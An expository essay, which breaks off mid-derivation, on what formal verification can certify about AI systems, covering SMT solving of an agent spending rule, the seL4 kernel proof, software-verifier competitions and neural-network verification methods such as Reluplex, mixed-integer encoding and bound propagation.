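# What theorem provers and learned representations can certify about AI systems

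## Two kinds of inference and what a certificate is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers apply it to circuits, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating-system kernels. A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights in those units, often millions of them, and usually nobody can explain what any one weight is for. But a trained network still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as Bollig points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), so in principle it is possible to prove things about it. The difficulty is finding properties that someone can write down and a proof that finishes.

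### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a system f, a set X of inputs and a property P. The question is whether

for all x in X: P(x, f(x)).

The property and its set of inputs together form the specification. The standard example for image classifiers is local robustness. Given an image and a small distance ε, X contains every image within ε of it, and P requires the network to give them all the same class. Fairness can be specified similarly with pairs of inputs, by requiring that any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. "This picture shows a dog" does not fit this form, because specifying it would require a formula for which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig observes that anyone who could write that formula would hardly need the network.

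Every such problem has a dual, the search for a counterexample. A counterexample is an x in X for which P fails, and P holds for all x in X exactly when there are none. One counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input. To prove the property, a verifier has to rule out counterexamples everywhere in X, which usually contains infinitely many points.

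Bollig gives a network small enough to check by hand, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden units: u₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), u₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) and u₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂). The output is 0.24u₁ + 0.84u₂ + 0.97u₃ + 0.07. It seems to approximate the larger of the two inputs, since (3, 2) gives 3.049 and (4, 9) gives 9.026. Suppose the specification requires an error of at most 0.1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then u₃ is zero, the other two sums cannot be negative, and the output simplifies to 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂. The error then lies between −0.006 and 0.07, so the property holds for that half of the square. It fails on part of the other half. At (10, 0), for example, u₂ is zero and the output is 10.853. The failures fill just under 4% of the square, so a test of twenty random points would miss them about 46% of the time.

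A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. For networks built from units like those above, and properties written in linear arithmetic, a verifier can be both sound and complete. Bollig obtains one by translating the network into a formula of a logic in which an algorithm can decide every sentence. A complete verifier may take longer than anyone will wait, however, and many practical verifiers give up completeness but remain sound.

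A deductive certificate, such as the argument about x₁ ≤ x₂, is a proof, or the verdict of a sound procedure, that a specification holds for every input in its set. A statistical certificate is a bound that holds with stated confidence and rests on random samples from a stated distribution. If twenty random points produce no failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of inputs drawn the same way fail. Such a guarantee is legitimate and often the only one available, but it does not rule out a failure at (10, 0), and it no longer applies if the inputs come from a different distribution.

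The last layer of a classifier typically turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, but these scores are not certificates of either kind. A score of 0.99 for "stop sign" need not mean a 99% chance of being right, because nothing in the arithmetic forces scores to match the frequency of correct answers. The score is also computed at a single input, so it gives no bound for an image that differs by one pixel. Accuracy on a benchmark comes closer to a statistical certificate, provided that the test inputs are random draws from the conditions of use. Often they are not. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note in *Deep Learning for AI* that the best systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory.

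### Long chains and wide evidence

Four people take four chairs in a row. Ann sits in chair 1, Ben sits two places to the right of Ann, Cem sits immediately to the left of Ben, and Dee takes the remaining chair. The solution is Ann, Cem, Ben, Dee. Even with only four variables, most placements depend on an earlier one, so one mistake can cause others. If a solver mistakenly puts Ben in chair 4, it will then put Cem in chair 3 and Dee in chair 2, making three of the four placements wrong.

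An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. Each number is weak evidence for "dog", and its neighbours carry nearly the same evidence, so an error in one seldom changes the classification. ResNet-50, a common image network, turns these numbers into an answer in 50 layers. Bengio and colleagues attribute the success of deep networks to this kind of composition, in which each layer combines the features of the layer below in many ways to form more abstract ones.

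Geoffrey Hinton drew a related distinction long before such networks worked well. Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, proposed that a network could do most of its processing by parallel constraint satisfaction, in which many units adjust to one another at once, and follow symbol-like pointers only a few times a second. In his 1990 sequel, quoted at length in the blog post *Inference and reasoning* (2016), he named the two modes. In "intuitive inference" a network settles once, guided by a great deal of stored knowledge, while in "rational inference" it settles several times in sequence. Hinton held that the two differ because rational inference changes which parts of the network are assigned to which things in the world along the way. He did not distinguish them by sequence, since even one settling takes many iterations. He added that the same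 task can be done in either way. For example, a chip may multiply two 32-bit numbers in one instruction but need a small program for longer ones.

Hinton's distinction does not depend on the number of variables. Sorting tasks into "few variables and many steps" and "many variables and few steps" is convenient, but it combines three quantities that can vary separately.

A large number of free variables does not by itself defeat symbolic methods. For their experiments on Boolean formulas in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) needed satisfying assignments, which are choices of true and false that make a formula true. They found them with SAT solvers, programs that search for such assignments, and with a sampler built on the same technology. Their largest formula had 486,193 variables and about 2.6 million clauses.

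Dependence among the variables partly explains how that is possible. In many large formulas, a small subset of variables determines all the rest, so the total number of variables greatly overstates how many can vary freely. The sampler that Tavares and colleagues used exploits such a subset where it is known. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but neither determines the other, so a solver cannot simply delete one of them. A local robustness specification makes the problem harder still, because it typically lets every pixel vary independently within ε and so leaves out the regularities of natural photographs that the network learned from.

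The length of the deduction is the least well defined of the three, because it depends on what counts as a step. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, consider the premises a, a → b, b → c and so on through e → f, with f as the goal. Modus ponens, the rule that derives b from a and a → b, reaches f in five applications, all of them necessary if it is the only rule. Adding a second rule that merges two implications into one allows 42 minimal proofs. Each still takes five rule applications, but no application occurs in all of them. Adding rules can make a necessary step avoidable, but never an avoidable step necessary.

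Problems labeled "depth 5" can require different numbers of steps in different reasoning benchmarks. Juran and colleagues found an average of 4.74 mandatory steps in ProofWriter, a collection of machine-generated logic exercises, and 2.08 in FLD×2, a similar collection. Logic-grid puzzles, the textbook case of chained reasoning, fit that description worst. In ZebraLogic, a benchmark of such puzzles, 71% of the cells that constraint propagation could fill had no mandatory step, mostly because several routes led to the same cell. Any kind of solver can get one cell right while ignoring most of the interactions that the designer built into the puzzle.

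### How well networks deduce

If every step of a deduction succeeds independently with the same probability, overall accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) states this as a hypothesis about language models. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), accuracy fell roughly as independence predicts when models had to fill in hidden steps of a proof, but it held steady or declined more gently with proof length when they had to check a finished proof.

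How well a model handles multi-step deduction depends heavily on whether it writes out its intermediate steps. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares models with and without training for extended reasoning on chains of simple links. DeepSeek-V3.2, which lacked this training, erred in about 4.4% of cases when the premises stated the link directly, 58% when it had to join two links, and about 85% when it had to join three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, erred in under 1% of cases, although its errors also accumulated with depth. Networks can evidently learn multi-step deduction, at least over short chains.

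Longer chains of inference are harder for language models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests eight models on automatically generated yes-or-no questions in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The 2,400 questions use simple logic, with no recursion, negation or dead ends, and a Prolog interpreter solves even the largest in half a second. All eight models did almost perfectly on shallow questions, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 67% at depth 20, where guessing scores 50%.

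Failures of deduction explain only part of that decline. Deeper programs are also longer, with a median of 62,000 tokens (word fragments) at the greatest depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore ran a second test on four open models, varying the depth while keeping programs at about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% on depth-0 questions in short programs, so length and depth each reduce accuracy. The output limit, 64,000 tokens for most models, may also have cut some attempts short, and newer models may well reach greater depths before their accuracy collapses.

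GPT-5.5's reasons for its correct answers are more troubling for certification than its score. At depth 22, it correctly judged 84 queries unprovable, but it identified the missing fact in only 34 of the reasoning summaries. In some of the others, it treated facts that the program does support as missing. This count is rough because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the reasoning, and the researchers had GPT-5.5 sort the summaries and checked a tenth by hand. *LogicGraph* (2026) similarly found that models seldom misread the premises and mostly erred by making invalid deductions or drawing conclusions from too few premises. Failures also increase with size on grid puzzles. The model in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) failed on 21.7% of large ZebraLogic puzzles and 79.6% of extra-large ones.

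The perfect score in the Boolean experiments is a very good estimate of accuracy on more examples of the same kind, but it is not a deductive certificate. Tavares and colleagues trained a small network, with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, to tell satisfying assignments from falsifying ones, and it reached 100% in cross-validation on the formula with 486,193 variables. On random formulas with only ten variables, single-layer networks never reached 100%, possibly because such formulas offer few satisfying examples to learn from. The task was to recognise solutions, which is easier than deriving them. The falsifying assignments were generated by coin flips, and a network might separate those from real solutions by surface statistics alone. The perfect score also comes from a sample with about 500 satisfying assignments, out of 2 to the power 486,193 possible inputs.

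### Where a network can stand in a proof

A proof can be about a network, as in the local robustness example. The verifier takes the weights as given and works out what they imply. The soundness of the result doesn't depend on how well the network was trained, though a badly trained network fails more specifications.

The network can also supply a candidate proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* has language models write proofs and runs them through a mechanical checker. The unreliability of long deductions does much less damage here. If the checker is sound, a wrong step leads only to a rejected attempt and some wasted computing time, so nobody has to trust the network.

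A proof needs careful interpretation when the specification itself contains a network. Bollig gives a formula for equivalence, which requires two networks to assign the same class to every input in a set. An engineer might want to prove this before replacing a large network with a smaller one. The large network then defines correct behaviour, so if it misclassifies an image of a white van in that set as open sky, a valid proof guarantees that the small one does too. The same problem arises when a rule for a driving system contains the phrase "a pedestrian ahead" and a trained detector determines when that phrase applies.

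Replacing the detector with a hand-written logical model would not remove the problem. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that the names of symbolic variables don't affect the mathematics, which runs the same if "sprinkler" and "rain" are replaced with random strings. Whether a variable called "tree" tracks trees is as open a question as whether a given neuron does. One commenter objected that five unlabelled parameters are plainly easier to make sense of than 5,000. They are easier to interpret, but that doesn't establish that a variable corresponds to anything in the world. A proof about braking for pedestrians covers the cases in which the pedestrian variable is true, and only measurement can show how often there is a person in the road in those cases.

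## How symbolic provers certify software and rules

Some requirements on an AI system can be checked without a trained detector. For example, a company might give an AI agent a payment tool and cap its spending at $200 a day. Ordinary software already stores the amount of each payment and the day's total, and decides whether a payment goes through. A symbolic prover can fully certify that this software enforces the cap, whatever payments the agent's network requests.

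### An SMT solver at work

Let a be the amount in dollars that the agent requests and s the amount it has already spent that day. A first draft of the rule allows a payment if a ≤ 50, or if the payee is on a trusted list and both a and s are at most 100. The specification caps daily spending at $200, so every allowed payment must satisfy s + a ≤ 200. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula over numbers, arrays or other data. Here it immediately finds a counterexample, such as a = 50 and s = 151, where the rule allows a payment that brings the total to $201. An agent making $50 payments would exceed the cap on the fifth. Requiring s ≤ 150 as well when a ≤ 50 repairs the first condition, and the rule then meets the specification.

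For the repaired rule, the solver has to show that none of the infinitely many pairs of a and s is a counterexample. Most SMT solvers do this with some version of DPLL(T). DPLL is a search over true and false values, named after its developers Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T is the theory that gives the formulas their meaning, here linear arithmetic.

The solver first abstracts the problem to Boolean logic by replacing each condition with a letter:

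- p: a ≤ 50
- q: s ≤ 150
- t: the payee is trusted
- u: a ≤ 100
- v: s ≤ 100
- f: s + a > 200 (the forbidden outcome)

Two more letters, x and y, stand for "the first route allows the payment" and "the second route allows it". A counterexample must make f true and at least one of x and y true. The letter x requires p and q, while y requires t, u and v. Nothing yet connects p or q with f, because the letters don't encode any arithmetic. The search then runs as follows.

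1. **Propagate.** f must be true. Nothing else follows yet.
2. **Choose.** The solver tries x = true.
3. **Propagate.** x requires p and q, so both become true.
4. **Consult the theory solver.** The arithmetic procedure receives a ≤ 50, s ≤ 150 and s + a > 200. Adding the first two gives s + a ≤ 200, which contradicts the third. It reports that p, q and f cannot all be true.
5. **Learn a clause.** Since x forces p and q, the solver records the shorter consequence "not x, or not f".
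6. **Backtrack.** The solver withdraws its choice of x. Because f is still true, the learned clause makes x false, so y must be true, and with it t, u and v.
7. **Consult the theory solver again.** a ≤ 100 and s ≤ 100 contradict s + a > 200. The solver has no choice left to withdraw, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

That verdict is a deductive certificate that no payment allowed by the rule takes the total above $200. Learning clauses, as in step 5, also lets the method handle much longer rules. If the formula had thirty more letters, "not x, or not f" would rule out every case where x and f are both true, without checking the roughly one billion combinations of the thirty letters' values.

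The proof is correct in the theory of ordinary integers, but a program that stores a and s as signed 32-bit numbers can overflow. With a = −2,147,483,648 and s = −1, both conditions of the first route hold, and the sum wraps around to 2,147,483,647. An SMT solver that uses the theory of fixed-width machine numbers would find this counterexample. Requiring a and s to be non-negative rules it out.

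Cloud providers use the same method for access policies, the rules on who may read or change which data. At Amazon Web Services, a tool called Zelkova translates customers' policies into SMT formulas. To check that a new policy is no more permissive than an approved one, the solver searches for a request that the new policy allows and the approved one refuses. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every request the formula can express, including requests that have never been logged.

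### Invariants and interactive proof

The solver's proof covers a single payment. To show that the cap holds all day, we need an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The statement s ≤ 200 is such an invariant. It is true in the morning, when s = 0. An allowed payment cannot take the total above 200, and a refused payment leaves s unchanged. By induction, the cap holds however many payments the agent requests.

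Many statements hold in every run of a program but are too weak to serve as invariants in a proof by induction. Suppose the program instead stores a remaining budget b, which starts at 200. It allows a payment when a ≤ b, then adds a to s and subtracts it from b. The cap still holds in every run, but s ≤ 200 is no longer enough for the induction. A state with s = 190 and b = 100 satisfies it, and a payment of 100 from there breaks it. The program never reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. The stronger invariant "s + b = 200 and b ≥ 0" does this, and it holds after every payment because a payment moves money from b to s without changing their sum, and the check a ≤ b keeps b from going below zero.

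Finding invariants like this is often the hardest part of verifying a program. In an interactive theorem prover, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, a person usually supplies them and divides the argument into lemmas. Automated search fills in many of the small steps. A proof kernel, a small piece of code inside the prover, checks every step, and in many provers it is the only code that can create a theorem. In those provers, a mistake in the automated search wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem, as with a language model's attempted proofs. Trusting an SMT solver's verdict means trusting much more code, unless the solver also prints a proof that a separate program can check.

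Long deductions are practical with symbolic provers for two reasons. First, the kernel stops errors from accumulating, so the ten-thousandth step is as reliable as the first. Second, people write programs, and proofs about them, in pieces. A lemma may have taken weeks to prove, but a later step uses only its statement, which typically involves a few variables even when the whole program has millions.

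### An operating-system kernel and what it cost

The best-known result of this kind is in *seL4*, where Klein, Andronick and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that the C code of the seL4 microkernel always follows its specification. An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that code to a minimum by running drivers and other services outside it as ordinary programs.

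They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, its scheduler may give the processor to any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification uses queues to choose the thread by priority and turn, and the C code implements those queues with pointers. A refinement proof connects each lower level to the one above it. The proof uses a relation that defines which abstract states match which concrete states. For every concrete step from c to c′, and every abstract state σ that matches c, there must be an abstract step from σ to some σ′ that matches c′. By induction, every run of the C code then matches a run that the abstract specification permits.

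About 80 invariants support the argument, and one group of them shows how a proof about a whole system can reduce to small steps. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing in the system still refers to that block. Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's records of who holds access to what are always complete and correctly ordered, so comparing a few nearby pointers is enough for this check. However, every operation in the kernel must preserve the invariants, even operations unrelated to memory reuse. In the first refinement proof, between the two specifications, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants and only 20% into proving the correspondence itself.

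The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and runs to 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, including libraries and generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the project took about 25 person-years, from design through verification. According to Klein and colleagues, the proof took about 20 of these, 9 for general tools and libraries and 11 for seL4 itself. They expected a second, similar kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof and 8 in total, about twice their estimate for a conventionally engineered kernel with no proof. At the seL4 rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying a million lines would still take nearly 1,500 person-years, if effort grows only in proportion to the amount of code. Language models that write proofs may reduce this effort.

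The proof connecting the executable specification to the C code also uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The effort needed to verify code again after a change varies widely. One new system call, which batched a sequence of existing ones, took a day to design and implement and less than a week to prove. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but violated central invariants, and it took about a person-year. For AI developers who rewrite their software every few weeks, the effort of repeated verification may matter more than that of the initial proof.

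### What the seL4 proof leaves out

A proof about a kernel depends on assumptions about everything beneath it. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler assumption is no longer needed on some architectures, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code. The other three assumptions remain. The proof also assumes that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The theorem that secrets do not leak between programs covers only the channels in the hardware model, which omits leaks through timing.

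The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. This is the project's own count, and it excludes code that the proof assumes correct. The page also quotes independent evidence about CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used six CPU-years generating random programs to expose compiler errors, and the CompCert version they were testing in early 2011 was the only compiler in which they could find no translation errors.

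Faults can turn up in the unproved code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, including verified configurations. A program with enough access rights could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The proof had assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only when the kernel uses them correctly. For the next release, the developers audited the code outside the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic, the AI developer, for reporting a number of the issues. An explicit list of assumptions at least shows auditors where to look.

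### Verification without a human prover

Most software will never get 20 person-years of proof work, so researchers also build verifiers that work without human help. These typically translate a program into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver. Loops are difficult because unrolling one ten times can reveal a bug in the first ten iterations but usually can't rule out one in the eleventh. To cover every iteration, the verifier has to find an invariant itself.

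*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. The competition had 36,402 tasks in C, each a program paired with one of six properties. The properties are that the program never calls a given function (usually one that signals an error), uses memory safely, frees all its memory, never overflows a signed integer, has no data race between threads, and always terminates. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. Where a suitable witness format existed, the verifier also had to supply a witness, such as a set of loop invariants, for a separate program to confirm.

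| Category | Tasks | Winner by score | Solved by winner | Wrong proofs by winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of a function | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 2 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 3 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 |
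| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 45% | 3 |

CPAchecker solved 59% of the full set, while the overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 45%. UAutomizer won because a correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported bug only one, and because the overall score weights each category equally. A wrong proof loses 32 points, and UAutomizer produced three among its nearly 12,000 claims that a program was correct. That is an excellent record for software, but a strictly sound verifier would produce none, and an engineer who relies on one of these verdicts is also trusting the tool's code.

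The software-systems category is the closest to production code. It includes Linux device drivers, common Unix utilities and the module that isolates virtual machines on recent Intel processors. The best tool in this category solved fewer than half the tasks. These percentages do not predict success on other programs, because the tasks are whatever people contributed to a public collection, and many deliberately test hard features.

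### Which parts of an AI system qualify

Permission rules are the easiest case because they are short, they usually have no loops, and their terms are fields in a request. The proof about the payment rule treats the agent's request as an arbitrary value, so it holds whether the network is well-behaved or manipulated. It certifies only the rule, and an agent can still do harm with less than $200.

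Code that isolates an agent's programs from other data and machines can have the same kind of guarantee. Klein and colleagues modelled user programs on the seL4 kernel as able to change anything in the memory accessible to them, so their proof covers buggy and malicious programs, and also neural networks. The seL4 Foundation reports proofs that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel prevents programs from altering data or learning information without authorisation. These guarantees hold only if the access rights are configured correctly and the proofs' assumptions about hardware and drivers are true.

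Communication protocols also suit these methods. A protocol between an agent, a human approver and a payment service might have only a dozen kinds of message. A typical property to prove is that the service never uses an approval for one payment to carry out another. The number of sessions is unlimited, so the proof needs an invariant, for instance that each approval carries the identifier of exactly one request.

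The libraries that run neural networks also contain a lot of ordinary code. A verifier can show that a matrix routine never reads outside its arrays or overflows an index, whatever the matrix's weights are. It can likewise check the chip's arithmetic circuits, which have a fixed width and an exact specification.

### Undecidable programs and the reply from design

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any verifier can do. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever outputs the administrator's password. Given any program M, we could write a new program that runs M with its output suppressed and prints the password if M finishes. The algorithm's answer for the new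 program would reveal whether M ever finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can decide for every program.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove a property of one particular program, and they can write programs that are easy to prove correct. Klein and colleagues designed their kernel this way. They banned function pointers from the C code and disabled interrupts while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points. They also moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, so they only had to prove that the allocation mechanism works. They found that designing for proof often led to a better design.

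I̶n̶

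## How a trained network is turned into a proof problem

A standard neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers without loops, so a verifier doesn't need to find loop invariants. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent verification either, because the network performs a known, finite list of operations. Verification is difficult because of the number of cases. Each unit typically behaves in one of two ways depending on the input, so 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations, which is a 91-digit number.

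### Weights and ReLUs as constraints

A unit, or neuron, first computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values, plus a constant. It then applies an activation function to z. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs h = max(0, z). Training has already fixed the weights, so the weighted sum is an ordinary linear equation. The ReLU is a choice between two linear cases:

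- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0
- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z

Many other components fit the same scheme. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections in networks like ResNet-50 are linear, and that taking the largest of several values is a choice among linear cases. Smooth activation functions have no linear pieces, but a verifier can enclose them between straight lines.

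The following network is small enough to verify by hand with every method in this section. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is y ≤ 2.5, which holds because the true maximum of y is 2. To prove it, a verifier adds the negation, y > 2.5, to the constraints and shows that no values satisfy all of them, as the SMT solver did for the payment rule. For an image classifier, the negation is that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one.

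Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, and fixing any one of them leaves a linear problem that standard algorithms solve quickly. Checking every combination is sound and complete, but it is infeasible for 300 ReLUs, which have 2^300 combinations. The methods below all try to avoid checking most of them.

### Reluplex

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts from values that may violate some of the variables' bounds. It repairs one variable at a time until every bound holds or it can show that no solution exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends this method to ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, z and h, which may temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It repairs these pairs in the same way as violated bounds, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

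A simplified run on the example starts with every variable at 0 and requires y to be at least 2.5. Reluplex raises y to 2.5 by raising h₁ and h₂, say to 2 and 0.5. Now h₁ doesn't match z₁, which is still 0. Raising z₁ to 2 makes x₁ and x₂ both 1, so z₂ is 0 while h₂ is 0.5. Raising z₂ to 0.5 as well would need x₁ = 1.25, which is out of range. Each repair violates another constraint, so after a set number of attempts Reluplex splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, h₂ must be at least 2.5, but z₂ never exceeds 2. If h₁ is on, splitting on h₂ leads to similar contradictions.

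When a solution exists, repairs alone may find it. Even when they don't, splitting on one ReLU often determines many others, because it narrows the range of values they can take. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, to score possible manoeuvres. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three quickly and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

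Realistic properties took much longer. One specification required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold (low scores are better) when a distant intruder was flying much more slowly than the aircraft itself. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. The number of splits was a negligible fraction of 2 to the power 300.

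A related specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice under similar conditions, and Reluplex found counterexamples to it in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen specification as well as from a faulty network.

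Reluplex's rules are sound and complete with exact arithmetic. The implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so it did not guarantee soundness, though it kept rounding errors small.

### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer solver optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. This allows one variable a to record whether a ReLU is off (a = 0) or on (a = 1). If z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, Tjeng and colleagues encode h = max(0, z) as

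h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·a forces h to be zero. When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z. The encoding is exact, and a verifier that uses it is sound and complete if the solver's arithmetic is exact.

In the example, z₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the two upper limits are h₁ ≤ 2a₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁). The solver starts with an easier problem, in which a₁ may be any number between 0 and 1. Adding the two inequalities eliminates a₁ and gives 2h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2, or

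h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1.

Together with h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁, this line encloses a triangle. The triangle is a relaxation of the ReLU, meaning a simpler set that contains every pair (z₁, h₁) the neuron can produce and some it cannot, such as (1, 1.5). The same holds for h₂. Maximising y over both triangles gives 3, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the relaxation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 although both are really 1. At that point a₁ and a₂ are 0.75. Both must be whole numbers, so the solver then tries a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1 separately.

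The bounds l and u largely determine how long verification takes. A ReLU is stable if it is always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0), and a stable ReLU needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The other, trained differently, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with ten times as many ReLUs (48,064) took only 46 seconds, partly because just 312 of them were unstable. The verifier could also rule out more of the rival classes in advance for the networks that were faster to verify, which explains part of the difference.

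Computing tight bounds also takes time, so the verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues starts with a fast method and uses a slower, tighter one only for neurons whose state remains undecided. The bounds should also be specific to the inputs in the specification. When the verifier instead computed them for all possible images, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the initial computation. Tighter bounds probably explain much of why this verifier succeeded where Gurobi had mostly failed in the Reluplex experiments, although the networks were different. It was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a digit's classification.

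### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic obtains l and u with the least computation. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and passes them forward layer by layer. To bound a weighted sum from above, it multiplies positive weights by upper bounds and negative weights by lower bounds. A ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. This takes about as much work as running the network twice.

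In the example, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The method is sound because y can never leave that interval, but it is incomplete because the upper bound of 4 is above 2.5, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

y cannot reach 4, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, and h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and discards the fact that both depend on x₂. The method takes little compute, but it loses the correlation among features, which makes a classifier tolerant of errors in single pixels.

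*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) isolates the effect using the same two sums without ReLUs. Here z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4, twice the true width.

The error compounds with depth. One method saves memory by using intervals in place of tighter bounds at some inner layers. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, this moved the final lower bounds by up to 5.6 in a network labelled as having four layers, and by up to 792 in one with six. The bounds remained sound, but bounds off by hundreds are useless for showing which of two class scores is larger.

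### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in terms of the inputs instead of a bare range. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, present a widely used version called CROWN. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

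CROWN then works backwards from the output. Wherever a neuron appears with a positive coefficient in an upper bound, CROWN replaces it with its upper line, and wherever the coefficient is negative, with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line is the one from the mixed-integer relaxation, 0.5z + 1, and substituting it for both neurons gives

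y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2.

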